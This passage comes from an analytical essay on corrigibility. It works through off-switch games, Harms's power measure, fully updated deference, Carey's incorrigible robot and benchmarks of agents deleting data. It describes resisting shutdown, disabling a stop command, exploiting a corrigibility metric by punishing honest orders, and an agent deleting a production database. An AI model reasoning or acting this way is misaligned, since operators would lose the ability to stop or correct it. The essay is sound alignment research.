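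Under the same rule, a purely corrigible agent may do terrible things. In one of Potham and Harms's cases, a principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns her and suggests disabling him instead, but she insists. The agent obeys, and Potham and Harms mark this as correct. Harms thinks misuse is probably the proposal's greatest flaw.

Harms's rule separates deference from knowledge of the principal, but his agent still uses that knowledge. In another case, the agent rereads its journal and imagines what the principal would think of its thoughts and actions. If it finds something she would probably correct, it tells her. This comes close to simulating her point of view, but the agent uses it to bring more decisions to her. Potham and Harms plan to compare ways of storing the agent's understanding of its principal, such as text in its prompt, in its weights or in a searchable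 database. They propose testing models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters but report no experiments.

### Measuring the principal's power

Harms also tried to define the goal mathematically. His starting point was that a person has power over something if her values affect her actions and her actions affect the result. To measure this, he imagines two sets of values, v and v′, drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q that favours simpler values. He then compares two outcomes:

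power = E[v(outcome if she holds v′ but acts as someone with v would)] − E[v(outcome if she holds v′ and acts on v′)]

E means the average over all the random draws, and v scores both outcomes. The first term is the average score when her action expresses v, and the second is the average score when it expresses v′. If the difference is large, what she does is affecting the outcome.

Harms applies this to Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. For a single person like Alice, v stays fixed and only v′ varies. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the others 17.75% of the time, for an average value of 44.5. If her orders expressed random values, she would be equally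 likely to get any dish, and the average would be 13.3. Her power over her diet is the difference, about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, it rises to about 57.

Now suppose the servants read her body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders. Alice gets pizza every time, but her order makes no difference to what they bring, so the two terms are equal and her power is zero. A machine that gives her what she wants while ignoring what she says therefore earns nothing, which is Harms's rule in numerical form.

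The machine also scores nothing on this measure by controlling her orders. Harms imagines a case where pizza is the easiest dish to provide, so the AI forces people to order it regardless of what they value. Both terms then describe the same pizza, so the difference is again zero.

A machine that maximised this measure would wait for an order even if it could predict what the order would be. Suppose the machine is almost certain that its principal wants it to shut down. If it shut down before she asked, it couldn't respond to a different request, so it stays on until she gives the order.

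Harms fixes Q in advance so that the machine can't increase the measure by changing people. If Q followed the machine's beliefs about Alice, the machine could raise her measured power by making her values more random. With a fixed Q, it can calculate her power without estimating what she actually wants.

To calculate its principal's power, the machine still needs a general model of how people with any given values would act, though it doesn't need a model of her in particular. In Alice's case, Harms assumes that she orders her favourite 90% of the time. For real people, the machine would need similar probabilities for every set of values in Q, including values that nobody holds. As in value learning, part of this model would have to come from the designer's assumptions.

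Harms's full measure of corrigibility also requires the machine to have at least a rough idea of the principal's actual values, as Harms acknowledged. This is because the measure multiplies the machine's effect on the principal's power by a score between 0 and 1, which falls if her values move away from what they would have been had the machine done nothing.

### An agent that punishes honest orders

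In 2025 Harms found that his measure of power rewards catastrophe. The measure subtracts its second term, so the machine can raise the total by making the outcome in that term worse. Harms had thought the machine couldn't exploit this without also damaging the first term. But the person's action always matches her values in the second term and usually doesn't in the first. A machine that can see both her action and her values can treat the two situations differently.

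In a simpler version of the queen example, three dishes are equally likely to be her favourite. Her favourite is worth 10 to her, the other two are worth 0, and a plate of ash is worth −10 whichever dish she prefers. She always orders whatever ranks highest under the values she is acting on.

| Servant's rule | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bring what she orders | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
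| Bring her order if it differs from her real favourite, and ash if it matches | 3.3 | −10 | 13.3 |

In the first term, v and v′ have different favourites two times in three. The second servant then brings the dish v favours, and otherwise brings ash, for an average score of 3.3. In the second term, her order always matches her real favourite, so this servant always brings ash, which scores −10. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the second servant's total is 13.3, twice the obedient servant's. Real people mostly order what they want, so this servant would nearly always bring them ash.

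In Harms's general version, the machine obeys people whose actions conflict with their values and makes the world as bad as it can for people who act on their values. He notes that it could easily do this by making itself incorrigible and turning much of the universe into garbage.

The obvious repair is to delete the second term, which would let the obedient servant in the example win 10 to 3.3, but Harms worries about what the machine would do when an order is unclear. It would gain by serving whatever values are most common in Q, and if most of them favour an AI that gathers power on their behalf, it might gather power until someone clarified the order. He also considered changing the second term so that the person's real values no longer match her action there. He believes this would leave the machine with nothing to gain from reading her mind, but the formula would be more complicated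 and would keep the minus sign. He decided to abandon the mathematics except as a cautionary tale. This affects Potham and Harms's plan, because one of their five training methods would use a formal measure of corrigibility as a reward, and they cite his.

A machine that could see only the principal's orders couldn't use this strategy, because it couldn't tell whether the orders matched her values. It would still have a milder incentive to carry out each order in the way that people with other values would most dislike, for example by bringing the pizza and burning the cake. Harms had already flagged this as a possible problem in 2024.

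Harms argues that designers can't rely on the machine learning about the principal's values only from her actions, though they might want to assume this. If they choose the machine's behaviour using a model that makes this assumption, and the machine can in fact learn her values in other ways, they don't know what it will do. He concludes that they have to teach the machine to ignore her values rather than assume that it doesn't know them.

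## Whether deference survives when the machine thinks it knows better

A machine with no strong view of its own has little reason to resist an order, whichever of the four positions its designers hold. The positions diverge when the machine is confident that the order is a mistake. In the basic off-switch game, the human is perfectly rational and never stops a good plan, so this case doesn't arise. Real operators sometimes stop good plans, and a machine that knows this can compare their mistakes with its own.

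### How much human error the robot tolerates

Take again the robot whose plan is worth +10 or −10 to the human. Let p be the probability it gives to the plan being good. Let e be the probability that the human decides wrongly, either by stopping a good plan or by allowing a bad one. The robot's two main options are then worth:

waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

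If p is at least one half, the robot waits only while e is no more than 1 − p. In other words, it tolerates human error up to its own chance of being wrong. (If p is below one half, the alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, and the robot waits while e is no more than p.) With a human who errs 10% of the time, the options compare as follows:

| Robot's confidence (p) | Error it tolerates | Waiting | Acting | Choice |
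|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 20% | 7 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 5% | 8.5 | 9 | Act |
| 0.99 | 1% | 8.9 | 9.8 | Act |

At this limit, an order to stop would leave the robot exactly 50% confident in its plan. If the person erred less often, the robot would conclude from the order that the plan was bad, but if she erred more often, it would still think the plan was good. So a confident robot leaves its switch alone only when it expects to agree with the person who presses it. The database agent was 95% confident and its operator erred 10% of the time, so it was still 68% confident that it should finish after she ordered it to stop. By the same numbers, it would have done better to disable the stop command before she could use it.

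Assuming equal stakes can understate how cautious the robot would be. If a bad plan costs 1,000 instead of 10, and the human still errs 10% of the time, the robot waits unless it puts the chance of disaster below about one in 900. Thorstad's argument that an order is evidence of danger relies on this kind of asymmetry, and he adds that the evidence would be stronger if people could express how worried they are. But this evidence restrains only a machine that gives disaster some probability and counts it as a disaster, and the agent that drugged people to satisfy them would have done neither.

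Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error in 2016, with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, the car shouldn't offer a child that young an easy way to switch it off. In their model, the human is more likely to make a mistake when little depends on it:

probability that she allows the plan = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here U is the plan's value to her and β measures her irrationality. With β at 5, she decides wrongly about 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and about 45% of the time when they are 1. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is:

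gain = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules it)

The slope is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. As the robot learns more, σ² shrinks and the gain disappears, but the possible loss remains. A robot that is certain of the plan's value defers only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also describes a robot's incentive to defer as weakened when it is both too certain of what the human wants and aware that she is irrational.

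### When each of them can see something different

Even a human who reasons perfectly can lose the last word if the machine has information that she lacks. Suppose the database agent can see whether last night's backup succeeded, and only the operator can see whether a large client is about to log on. All four combinations are equally likely, and finishing the migration is worth:

| | No client due | Client due |
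|---|---|---|
| Backup succeeded | +10 | +2 |
| Backup failed | +10 | −10 |

If the agent always asks, the operator stops it whenever a client is due, because finishing is then worth −4 on average. Always asking earns an average of 5. If the agent asks only when the backup has failed and otherwise goes ahead, the average rises to 5.5. The agent therefore serves the operator better by sometimes bypassing her, even though she makes the best decision she can with what she knows.

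Garber and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), prove that this can happen when both players play optimally, even if the human is perfectly rational. Extra communication never lowers the players' best expected payoff. In the database example, one message about the backup would let the agent ask every time and still average 5.5. But Garber and colleagues also found that adding a limited channel can make a machine defer less, because it allows joint strategies that weren't available before. This matters in practice because agents often have to summarise more data than their operators could read.

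### Fully updated deference

So far the robot's confidence has stayed fixed, but a value learner is supposed to become more confident as it observes people. Suppose it starts out 60% confident in its plan and its operator is right 90% of the time. If it then finds one other piece of evidence for the plan, as reliable as her judgment, its confidence rises to 93%. It would now wait only for an operator who is wrong less than 7% of the time, and she is wrong 10% of the time, so it no longer waits for her.

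Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about its goal only from what the human does with the switch. They noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the point into Yudkowsky's main objection to deference based on uncertainty. In its example, a machine gives each of three candidate payoff functions a one-third chance of being correct. No single outcome does well under all three. The machine starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first is wrong. It now gives each of the other two a one-half chance.

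Suppose the machine could score 100 if it knew the right function, but only 40 by pursuing a compromise. People left to themselves would score 60, because they are less capable than the machine but act on the right function. Shutting down is then worth more than the compromise. This depends on the candidate functions being very different. If they were the number of paperclips and the number of staples, a universe half full of each would probably score better than anything people would do, and the machine would refuse to shut down even at this stage.

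But the machine can also stay on, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If the learning lowers the payoff by 5, this option is worth 95. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything more.

If designers convinced the machine that it couldn't learn the right function by watching people, they would remove its reason to shut down. It was willing to shut down only because it expected people to act in a way that suits the right function, and people who act that way reveal which function it is. If the machine has some doubt that no observation could resolve, it averages over the remaining possibilities and treats the result as a fixed goal. It would then resist programmers who wanted to change how it learns, just as a machine with a fixed goal resists a new one.

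Russell answered this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that appeared in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He made three points about shutdown:

- A sound learner starts with weak beliefs about human preferences and refines them gradually. It should never be absolutely certain of something false, and while it can still learn, it will choose cautious actions and ask permission.
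- "Keep observing" is itself a plan that the machine can announce. If the plan might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine has a reason to let people veto it.
- Suppose the machine's initial beliefs exclude people's true payoff but include one that would give them 99.9% of its value. They would still probably be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

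Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also predict when it will stop and protect itself in advance. He added that a machine that ends up with the right goal would be safe without deferring to anyone, but still wouldn't let people edit it.

Russell is right that a sound learner never becomes certain, but the robot in the off-switch game can stop deferring to the human without being certain. When the stakes are equal, its doubt only has to fall below the human's error rate, which doesn't fall just because the robot has learned more.

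The second point has a similar weakness, because asking permission to keep observing is useful only if the machine could learn something from a refusal. In the example above, the machine expects staying on to be worth 95 and shutdown to be worth 60 whichever function is right, so it would treat a refusal as a mistake.

Russell's third point is more persuasive, but it is a reason to do without deference, and it assumes the machine's final estimate will be close to the truth. Astral Codex Ten identified the crux as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

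### When the machine's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how this could happen. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

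The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it believes about θ. If the human tells it to do something else, it treats the order as one of the rare random mistakes its model allows for. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting losses lower the average by 2.5, so the human can't expect a net gain however well she plays.

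Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order too. The human does better if the robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown command. She can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the place where the command works, it does so to avoid even a small risk of an unwanted shutdown, since it expects the human to make a mistake less than 1% of the time.

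Carey also examined a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the model predicts poorly, the robot defers permanently. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell two of its actions apart and always performs the worse one. It predicts every order correctly, passes the trial and then keeps performing the worse action indefinitely, even if the better one is shutting down.

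Thorstad would want more evidence that real systems could be so badly mistaken. He argues that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after they have emphatically warned it not to. This is a fair objection to the most extreme scenarios, particularly for systems that learn from human language. It applies less to ordinary decisions, where a modest overestimate of p or e is enough to change what the robot does.

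A careful programmer might catch a mistake like Carey's sign error, but careful programming doesn't remove the problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They start from the limit on value learning noted earlier, that behaviour alone doesn't reveal both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. An operator who halts 30 migrations out of 100 may have judged all 100 correctly, may have judged all 100 wrongly, or may have no preference and simply act that way.

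Scientists often settle such questions by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit, including those in which a person always chooses what they want least.

The off-switch robot therefore can't measure e just by watching its operator. If she halts a plan that it rates highly, it may have overestimated the plan or she may have made a mistake, and the robot can't tell which from her past orders alone. If its designers underestimated her reliability, the robot may count her correct orders as further evidence that she is unreliable.

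In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why a machine might not defer. It may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences, and it may not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected payoff and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A trained system might follow a different decision rule, and some of these, including some that give extra weight to bad outcomes, can lead an agent to turn down free information.

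Designers could respond by choosing a model of the human because it gives her control, even if another model is more accurate. In the building game described earlier, the human could steer the robot to either shape when it read her moves as deliberate signals. Other researchers had worried that such a robot would make mistakes with people who weren't signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that assuming people are signalling makes the robot respond more to what they do, whether or not the assumption is accurate.

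*The Oversight Game* tries to make an agent defer by penalizing it for asking and for unsafe actions, with designers setting the size of each penalty. In a simple grid world, the human doesn't know the agent's task and can only pick a random move that avoids lava. The agent still learns to ask her when it is near lava and to act alone elsewhere, so a human who knows less than the machine can still be worth consulting. The paper proves that under certain conditions, an agent can't gain from acting more independently if doing so makes the human worse off. Designers have to set the penalties so that these conditions hold. If they don't, the human has no other protection, because in this game she can't override an agent that doesn't ask.

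### Hart and Raz on authority

Philosophers of law have studied the same problem in people who receive an order they think is wrong. H. L. A. Hart, in *Essays on Bentham* (1982), argued that someone who gives a command intends it to be a reason for action whatever its content. An officer who tells a soldier to march, halt or clean a rifle expects the soldier to do it because of the order, whether or not it seems a good idea. The officer also intends the order to replace the soldier's own deliberation about what to do.

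A machine that obeys a signal works in much the same way. Nayebi's agent, for example, gets the same payoff for waiting however good its plan is. Like the soldier, it needs to know who is giving the order but not what that person is thinking. Hart's account describes what it is to treat an order as authoritative, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves to be obeyed. A car that treated every passenger's order this way would stop when the toddler told it to.

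Joseph Raz held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to judge those reasons themselves. The off-switch robot follows much the same rule, because it defers to the human when that is the better way to get what she wants. In the version with errors and equal stakes, a confident robot waits exactly when the human is no more likely to be wrong than it is.

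Raz holds that a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the case. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to accept the ruling. If one of them treats the ruling as one more argument and follows it only when the arguments favour it on balance, he hasn't really accepted arbitration. Either of them may still believe the arbitrator is wrong, provided he doesn't act on that belief. The off-switch robot, by contrast, decides afresh in each case whether the human is reliable enough to defer to, using its current beliefs about p and e.

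Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses the main argument for this bar, the track-record argument, which he credits to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if an authority is more reliable than you, mixing your own judgment with its verdict risks making you less accurate than simply following it would.

Lange thinks a user should normally defer to a reliable AI system about what to believe, but should reconsider when the question is outside the system's tested domain, the system shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. If the machine defers to a person instead, the last exception would cover a large share of the orders it receives, because the database agent nearly always has information that its operator hasn't considered.

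Whether barring a machine from reweighing its operator's orders improves decisions depends on how well the machine's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the machine is 95% confident in half its cases and 65% confident in the rest, while its operator is right 90% of the time in each half. If the machine reweighs her orders, it will overrule her in the first half and obey her in the second.

| | Always obeys | Reweighs each order |
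|---|---|---|
| Right in 95% of the cases where it is 95% confident | 90% correct | 92.5% correct |
| Right in only 70% of those cases | 90% correct | 80% correct |

With the bar, results are 2.5 percentage points worse if the machine's confidence is accurate and 10 points better if the machine is overconfident. The machine is equally sure of itself either way, so its confidence can't be used to tell which case applies. Outside tests can help, as long as the test cases resemble those the machine will meet in use.

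### Can a designer build the bar in?

One way to keep a machine deferring when it thinks it knows better would be to teach it that its confidence is unreliable. But Arbital points out that the machine can treat this like any other evidence. If it learns that it is right only 70% of the time when it feels 95% sure, it will lower its confidence and reconsider whether to obey. It would stop reconsidering only if it expected its reasoning to be wrong even after every such adjustment.

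Yudkowsky compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, has told a man that he will choose wrongly whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. The machine would similarly have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Yudkowsky proposes this as a research direction and says it is unclear whether any decision theory would produce reasoning that designers could use.

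A designer could instead cap the machine's confidence. If the off-switch robot can't treat p as higher than 0.85, and the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is always worth more than acting (7.5 against 7 at the cap). But if the cap applies to all the robot's decisions, it makes the robot worse at its job. If it applies only to the decision about bypassing the human, it amounts to a rule of obedience. That rule is fragile, because if the robot comes to believe that she errs 20% of the time, the value of waiting at the cap falls to 6.5, below the 7 for acting, and the robot bypasses her again.

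Carey recommends a separate shutdown module, small and simple enough for people to verify, that would detect shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The rest could still be a value learner, but it should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. These incentives would have to hold even if the designers had made large mistakes in the system's goal or initial beliefs. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but doesn't provide a design.

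A bar on reweighing orders wouldn't be enough to preserve deference. Raz's bar applies only once an authority has issued a directive, so a machine that must obey every order it receives can still gain by preventing orders from arriving. Carey's faulty robot did this by avoiding the place where the shutdown command worked. The designer also has to remove the machine's incentive to influence the signal, which is the purpose of indifference and incomplete preferences.

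A built-in bar also needs limits, because without them the car would obey even the toddler. Raz discussed limits that a subject could apply without redoing the authority's work, and distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. The total of a long column of numbers may be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again. But if exactly one of the numbers includes a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if the error is tiny.

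A machine could apply similarly simple tests to orders. The car could check that the person pressing the switch is an adult, and the database agent could check that the operator's login gives her authority over this database. Neither check requires the machine to work out why someone wants it to stop or whether stopping is wise.

These tests won't detect that an authorised operator has misread her screen, so the agent will halt a good migration if she tells it to. A designer who builds in the bar accepts that loss because she expects the operator's mistakes to do less harm overall than an overconfident machine would. The designer still has to estimate the operator's reliability, but she can do so before the machine runs and correct the estimate later. A value learner makes that estimate itself and relies on it at the moment it disagrees with the operator.

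## Whether an instruction can be followed without modelling what the speaker meant

Even a machine that never reconsiders its orders has to know what they are. With a stop button, the designers settle this when they decide what pressing it does. But most commands are sentences, and a sentence usually fits several actions. If a machine can choose between those actions only by working out what the speaker had in mind, deference without a detailed model of the human will work for buttons and little else. Interpretation can also let an agent evade a ban on second-guessing its orders, because an agent that is free to decide what its operator "really meant" can read its own plan into almost any order.

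### One order, three readings

Suppose the database agent's operator tells it to "free up space on this server". The disk holds 1,000 GB, of which 50 GB is free. The rest consists of:

- 400 GB of nightly backups
- 250 GB in a test copy of the customer database
- 200 GB in the live customer database
- 100 GB of caches and temporary files, which programs recreate when they need them

The operator wants to run another migration tonight, which needs 300 GB of free space. She made the test copy last week to rehearse the migration and thinks nobody needs the copy any more. She mentioned none of this in her order.

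| How the agent reads the order | What it deletes | Free space afterwards | Cost if the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literally | The backups, the largest item the server can run without | 450 GB | If the live database fails, the company can't restore it |
| By its public meaning | The caches and temporary files | 150 GB | The migration runs out of room and she has to give another order |
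| By what this speaker has in mind | The test copy | 300 GB | If a colleague still needs the copy, he loses a week's work |

The literal agent doesn't violate the wording of the instruction, since deleting backups does free up space, but its mistake is the most damaging of the three. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test environment, deleted a company's production database along with its backups.

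The second agent follows the meaning that server administrators ordinarily give the phrase. In this case it does too little, which is easy to correct. But following the ordinary meaning isn't always the safe choice, because a temporary file may hold the only evidence of a fault that someone is investigating.

Only the third agent gives the operator what she wants. To do so, it has to attribute to her a plan and a belief she hasn't mentioned. If her belief about the copy is wrong, the agent will act on her mistake before she has said anything a colleague could correct.

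### The case for modelling the speaker

The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something by her words if she intends them to have an effect on a listener, partly through the listener's recognising that intention. What she means is then a fact about her mind, so a listener who ignores her mind will sometimes misunderstand her. Grice's account also limits what she can mean. If the operator knows that the agent has never heard of tonight's migration, she can't expect it to work out that she wants the test copy gone. Even if she hopes for that result, it isn't what she means by her order.

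Grice also explained how listeners get more from a sentence than its literal content. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "some of the apples are red", which people often take to imply that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

Models of rational speakers describe how an agent can calculate what a speaker meant. They start with a literal listener, who accepts any meaning the words allow, and add a speaker who chooses her words to convey her meaning to that listener. The agent then reasons backwards from the words she chose to the meaning she intended.

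Suppose the operator says "delete some of the backups", and the agent had thought it equally likely that she wanted to delete all of them or only some. Deleting all of them also deletes some, so a literal listener still gives each possibility 50%. If she wanted to keep some, she would have to say "some". If she wanted them all deleted, she could say either word, but a literal listener would always understand her if she said "all" and only half the time if she said "some". If she chooses words in proportion to their chance of being understood, she says "all" two times in three. An agent that reasons this way and hears "some" should therefore think it 75% likely that she wants to keep some backups.

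The model in this calculation includes the words available to the speaker and assumes that she chooses them sensibly, but it contains no information about her plans or what is on her screen. It would therefore give the same answer for any competent speaker of English.

Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to goals that a designer writes down. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function for a world of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava, which she never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat her reward function as evidence about the goal she intended:

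P(stated goal | intended goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the score that the behaviour produced by the stated goal in the training world would get on the intended goal, and β measures how good the designer is at writing goals. The training world had no lava, so a goal that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as a goal that ignored it. The robot therefore can't learn from Alice's reward function how she regards lava. It chooses the route with the highest worst-case score across the goals she might have intended.

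In simulations on maps that were 5% lava, robots that used this method drove onto lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no sensor category for lava. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labelled every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots, and its labels made it harder for the other robots to infer which goals Alice might have intended.

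The same reasoning would protect the backups. Suppose the operator had tested a standing order to "keep as much space free as possible" on a machine that held only caches. The order would have worked equally well there whether or not she cared about backups, so its success is no evidence that she would accept losing them. To reason this way, the agent needs to know where she tested the order and roughly how careful she is, but not how she thinks.

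Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot using this method plans for the worst, so it also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The goals the robot considers must include the designer's real goal or something close to it, and their model doesn't cover designers who make systematic mistakes. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to dealing with badly stated goals.

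Agents that are supposed to object to bad orders need a richer model of the speaker. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a guide robot whose handler tells it to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing she can't safely navigate. To suggest a better route in time, the robot has to infer where she is going and how she plans to get there, which Mirsky says requires a theory of mind. A robot that simply took the turn would need a much simpler model of her, but she would find out about the crossing only when she reached it. Alternatively, the robot could ask her where she is going.

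### What a reasonable agent would understand

People who act for others face the same problem, and the law judges them by a more public standard. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under her control. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it done, in accordance with her "manifestations" to the agent, meaning what she expresses through her words and conduct.

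Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* divides this into two tests: whether the agent's belief is reasonable, and whether it comes from something the principal said or did. An agent that deleted the test copy on a hunch would fail the second test even if the hunch was right. If the operator had told it on Tuesday that she had finished with the copy, the deletion would be much easier to defend.

Section 2.02 extends the agent's authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of an order to fix some brakes, which plausibly covers buying the necessary parts but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Real cases can be harder to judge. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over whether roofers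 who opened packs of shingles had committed the homeowners to terms printed on the packaging.

Under section 2.02, if the agent knows that the principal gives her words a particular meaning, that meaning takes priority over the public one. If it knows of none, the test is what a reasonable person in its position would understand. Suppose the operator always says "this server" when she means the test machine. An agent that knows this should read her order that way, even though nobody else would. It needs a record of how she talks, which is a small model of her but much less than a simulation.

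A designer could borrow this standard to stop an agent from second-guessing orders when it interprets them. During the first migration, the agent could predict that the operator would have said "carry on" if she had known about the backup, but she never gave that order. A rule modelled on agency law would let the agent use her words and conduct to work out what she had ordered, but not to replace it with what she would have ordered if better informed. This fits Harms's rule against pursuing wants that the principal hasn't directed the agent to pursue.

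The weak point is the word "objectives". A confident agent might decide that deleting the backups was incidental to making room for the migration, and only the requirement of reasonableness restrains it. When a human agent gets this wrong, a court can award damages afterwards, but that is little help when an AI agent can delete the company's only backups in seconds.

### Whose minds a public standard contains

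One objection is that a "reasonable person" is itself a model of a mind. To know that it can delete caches but not backups when asked for a cleanup, an agent has to know that people worry about losing data and seldom say so. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for more research on AI without human models, but concedes that it is hard to see how to automate turning vague tasks into correct specifications without modelling humans. A machine that knew nothing about people therefore couldn't apply a public standard, and could obey only sentences that people had defined in advance.

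The reply is that applying a public standard requires knowing a community, not simulating one person. Much of what system administrators regard as disposable is the same whoever gives the order, so designers can write it down, test the agent on it and correct mistakes before anyone relies on the agent. This is harder with a model of one operator that the agent builds as it works.

This reply holds only if the agent uses the reasonable-operator standard to decide what the order was. An agent that knows how reasonable operators think could also conclude that a reasonable operator wouldn't have typed "stop", and carry on. Overruling the operator based on a model of people in general is no more deferential than overruling her based on a model of her in particular.

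A community can also be defined broadly or narrowly. A database administrator and a video editor may disagree about which files are temporary, so the agent needs to know which kind of person is speaking. It might then distinguish administrators at banks from those at start-ups, and cautious administrators from careless ones. The more finely it sorts people, the closer its public standard comes to a profile of one person.

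### Asking instead of inferring

An agent that doesn't know what an order means can ask. In Potham and Harms's example, a principal says "maximize company profits", and the corrigible agent asks what timeframe she has in mind, which methods are off limits and whether it should flag harm to others. The database agent could similarly list the backups, the test copy and the caches with their sizes. If the operator picks the test copy, the agent can delete it without learning about the migration.

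The agent still has to recognise when to ask. The REVOIR assistant described earlier predicted the user's answers to decide whether a question was worth her time. A simpler rule would be to ask before deleting anything that the system can't recreate. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the operator means the test copy, and that deleting the wrong copy would take up 40 hours of a colleague's time. The expected loss is four hours, while the operator can answer in less than a minute. Under the rule, the agent would ask the same question without estimating what she means, because the rule depends only on whether the system can recreate the file.

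Ji and colleagues tested how agents handle orders of this kind. Their benchmark has 69 families of maintenance task, many of them deletions such as clearing a build cache or removing old branches of code. They wrote 32 versions of each order, 2,208 in all, varying how clearly the order stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or damage a shared system. The agents could act without approval for each step.

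Ji and colleagues tested three models in five combinations with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. The agents acted on the wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 27–46% of all runs, depending on the combination. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe and successful. With the vaguest targets, that share fell to 9%, and the agent acted on the wrong target in 75% of those runs.

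Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% of runs with one harness and 45% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, perhaps because a question like "which of these branches?" is easy to ask. They acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), so they don't seem to follow anything like the rule about irreversible deletions on their own. The benchmark accepts only one correct action per task, so some defensible guesses count as errors. None of the three models was among the strongest available at the time.

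Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and still found that agents seldom ask for clarification. They took 48 tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version, including the complete one, three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs on the incomplete versions with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth.

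Nobody answered these questions. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answers by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. One likely reason is that agents notice a missing goal more readily than an ambiguous one such as "Free up space," which sounds complete but doesn't specify a file or an amount.

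Agents rarely asked about constraints. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke at least one of the unstated rules. The agents weren't disobeying, since nobody had told them the rules, but the result shows that asking only helps when an agent suspects something is missing.

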